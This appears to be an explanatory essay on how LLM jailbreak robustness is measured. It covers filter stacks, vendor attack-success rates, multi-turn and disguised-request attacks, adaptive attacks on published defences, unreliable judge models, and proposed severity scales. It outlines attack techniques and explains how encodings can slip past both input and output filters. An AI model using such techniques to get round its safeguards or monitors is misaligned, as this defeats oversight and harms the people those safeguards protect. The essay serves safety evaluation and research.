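The system is safe if S(x) is outside H for every prompt x. It can be safe even when the model's own reply g(x) is harmful for many prompts, as long as a filter catches every harmful reply. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, covers both model-level and system-level safeguards.

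If the input filter, the model and the output filter each let 10% of attacks through and their errors were independent, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. In practice the errors are likely to coincide, because an encoding that hides a request from the input filter may also hide the reply from the output filter. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend that companies also monitor the model's reasoning and internal activations, which can show that it is complying even when the visible reply is in code.

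Researchers usually measure perturbation robustness on f, the model's own answer. Filters around a chatbot don't help it read a misspelt arithmetic problem, so a company can make its system much safer without making the model more robust to perturbations. The filters may even make the system less robust, because a harmless request close to the boundary of what they block could pass in one wording and be blocked in another.

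But perturbation robustness matters a great deal for the filters themselves. Pinneri and Louizos found that paraphrasing a text often changes how open guard models classify it.

### One model, several verdicts

The cloud company Ubicloud scored DeepSeek V4 Pro 93.5 out of 100 for jailbreak resistance on a test that used PAIR and GCG. Struppek and colleagues jailbroke the same model almost every time. Both results can be correct, because a model that resists these two well-known attacks from 2023 can still be jailbroken by a false claim of authority.

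Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker kept trying. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4. Over several turns, the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%. GPT-5.4 did even worse when Galisai and colleagues disguised harmful requests as literature and scholarship, so Cisco's single-message rate understates how easily the model can be jailbroken.

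Switching from single-turn to multi-turn attacks raised success rates by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, but lowered them for all three of Amazon's Nova models. Turning on reasoning lowered the multi-turn rate for Grok 4.1 Fast by about 45 points. A test result therefore describes a model under particular settings, which customers of a finished product may not be able to see.

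Results also go out of date quickly. In August, the security company F5 (2026) agreed with FAR.AI, ranking Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on its leaderboard. But a newer version, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 High third, so the July result may be weak evidence about xAI's current models.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of the models released in November 2026. It estimates the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of success after about 50 tries on GPT and 12 on Gemini. For biological weapons, Gemini's single-attempt figure is 6.2%. These figures can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's, because an attack that works once may not work for the next request.

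A defence can look stronger when its developers test it than when others do. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

### When the judge is wrong

A success rate also depends on how reliable the judge model is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well such judges cope with replies to attacks. The researchers used four open models and five methods, ranging from plain requests repeated many times to GCG, PAIR and random typos. They had one judge model pick out the replies it considered harmful, then had people label 6,642 of these. People agreed that the reply was harmful in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless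 replies the wrong way round.)

The researchers then compared the human labels with the verdicts of four other judges, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's judge. They balanced one sample of 2,746 replies so that half were harmful. They concluded that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

The sample contained only replies that the first judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that almost any judge would recognise, so the result doesn't show that judge models are wrong about half of all replies. But the flagged replies are the ones counted in an attack success rate. The problem is worst for attacks that make many attempts, such as the typo attack, which made up to 10,000 per request.

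The paper's correction is to multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. With a precision of 22%, a reported rate of 80% would fall to about 18%. That is reasonable when each success rests on one flagged reply. If an attack produced five flagged replies to the same request and the judge's errors were independent, the chance that at least one was truly harmful would be

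1 − 0.78⁵ ≈ 71%.

The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request. The gain would probably be smaller than if the judge's errors were independent, since a judge that misclassifies one reply may misclassify similar ones.

FAR.AI's threshold gives better protection against false positives. A judge that wrongly marks 2.3% of failed attempts as successes would produce about two false positives in 72 requests, far short of the 54 successes that a universal jailbreak needs. Even at 7.6%, the judge's error rate for chemical threats, it would produce five or six. Such errors can't explain the hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini.

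### Counting the attacker's effort

Attack success rates don't measure how long a jailbreak takes, so a rate of 100% can hide a large improvement in safeguards. Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although testers still broke them in the end. The time also varied by subject, with about 5 hours needed to get help with biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

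Nasr and colleagues ignore such differences. They assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day should not count as secure in the way good encryption does. This is the right standard for a claim that a defence cannot be broken. But a company without an unbreakable defence still has to choose between imperfect ones, and a delay of several hours gives it time to notice an attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* mentions that companies frequently suspend accounts that submit harmful requests, a safeguard that a success rate per request does not measure.

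Cost also has weaknesses as a measure. FAR.AI's prices are for an attacker who already has its toolkit. They also measure the cost of finding a jailbreak. Once someone publishes it, everyone else can use it for almost nothing, as with the 15-minute attack on DeepSeek. When testers find no jailbreak, the price partly depends on how well they searched. ARCA often missed solutions known to exist, and a better search might likewise have found a jailbreak for less than the $14,000 given as a lower bound.

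### Grading jailbreaks by what they give an attacker

Neither a success rate nor a price measures how much harm a jailbreak makes possible, and outside researchers and developers often disagree about how much that is. Gleave and colleagues write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports but dispute how serious the jailbreaks are, and that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report one.

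In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common scale for grading jailbreaks by the capability an attacker gains, the scope of that gain and how easy the jailbreak is to deploy. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

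A draft that Anthropic published in July covers similar ground for cyberattacks and shows how such grading could work. It has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The highest score requires output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds it up.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks on which the same technique works.
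- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work gets none.

The sum of the scores sets a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is automatically rated level 0. Reviewers may raise the level, for instance when a narrow technique reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

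Anthropic's scale doesn't measure how far an attack changes the input, so a single typo and a hundred-page story get the same grade if they provide the same help and are equally easy to find and use. A perturbation bound limits that distance but doesn't account for how much damage an error could do. The scale's criteria for how easy an attack is to find and use come closest to a bound because they concern what the attacker has to do, but they measure human effort rather than altered pixels or words.

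The grade also depends on the date. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Just before then, the jailbreak would have been severe, because no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would be level 0, even though the model's behaviour is the same, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. In contrast, a proof that no change of 8/255 can alter a classifier's label remains true as long as the classifier stays the same.

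Under the strict definition of safety, a single harmful reply proves a system unsafe. On Anthropic's scale, the same reply may count as level 0 if it offers nothing that a search engine wouldn't. The scale is more useful to a company deciding what to repair first, but somebody has to judge what attackers could already do, and that may be the developer whose product is at fault. FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't require this judgement because it measures less. Its threshold tests for breadth and its price estimates how easily a jailbreak can be discovered, but Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful replies were accurate or gave an attacker any advantage.
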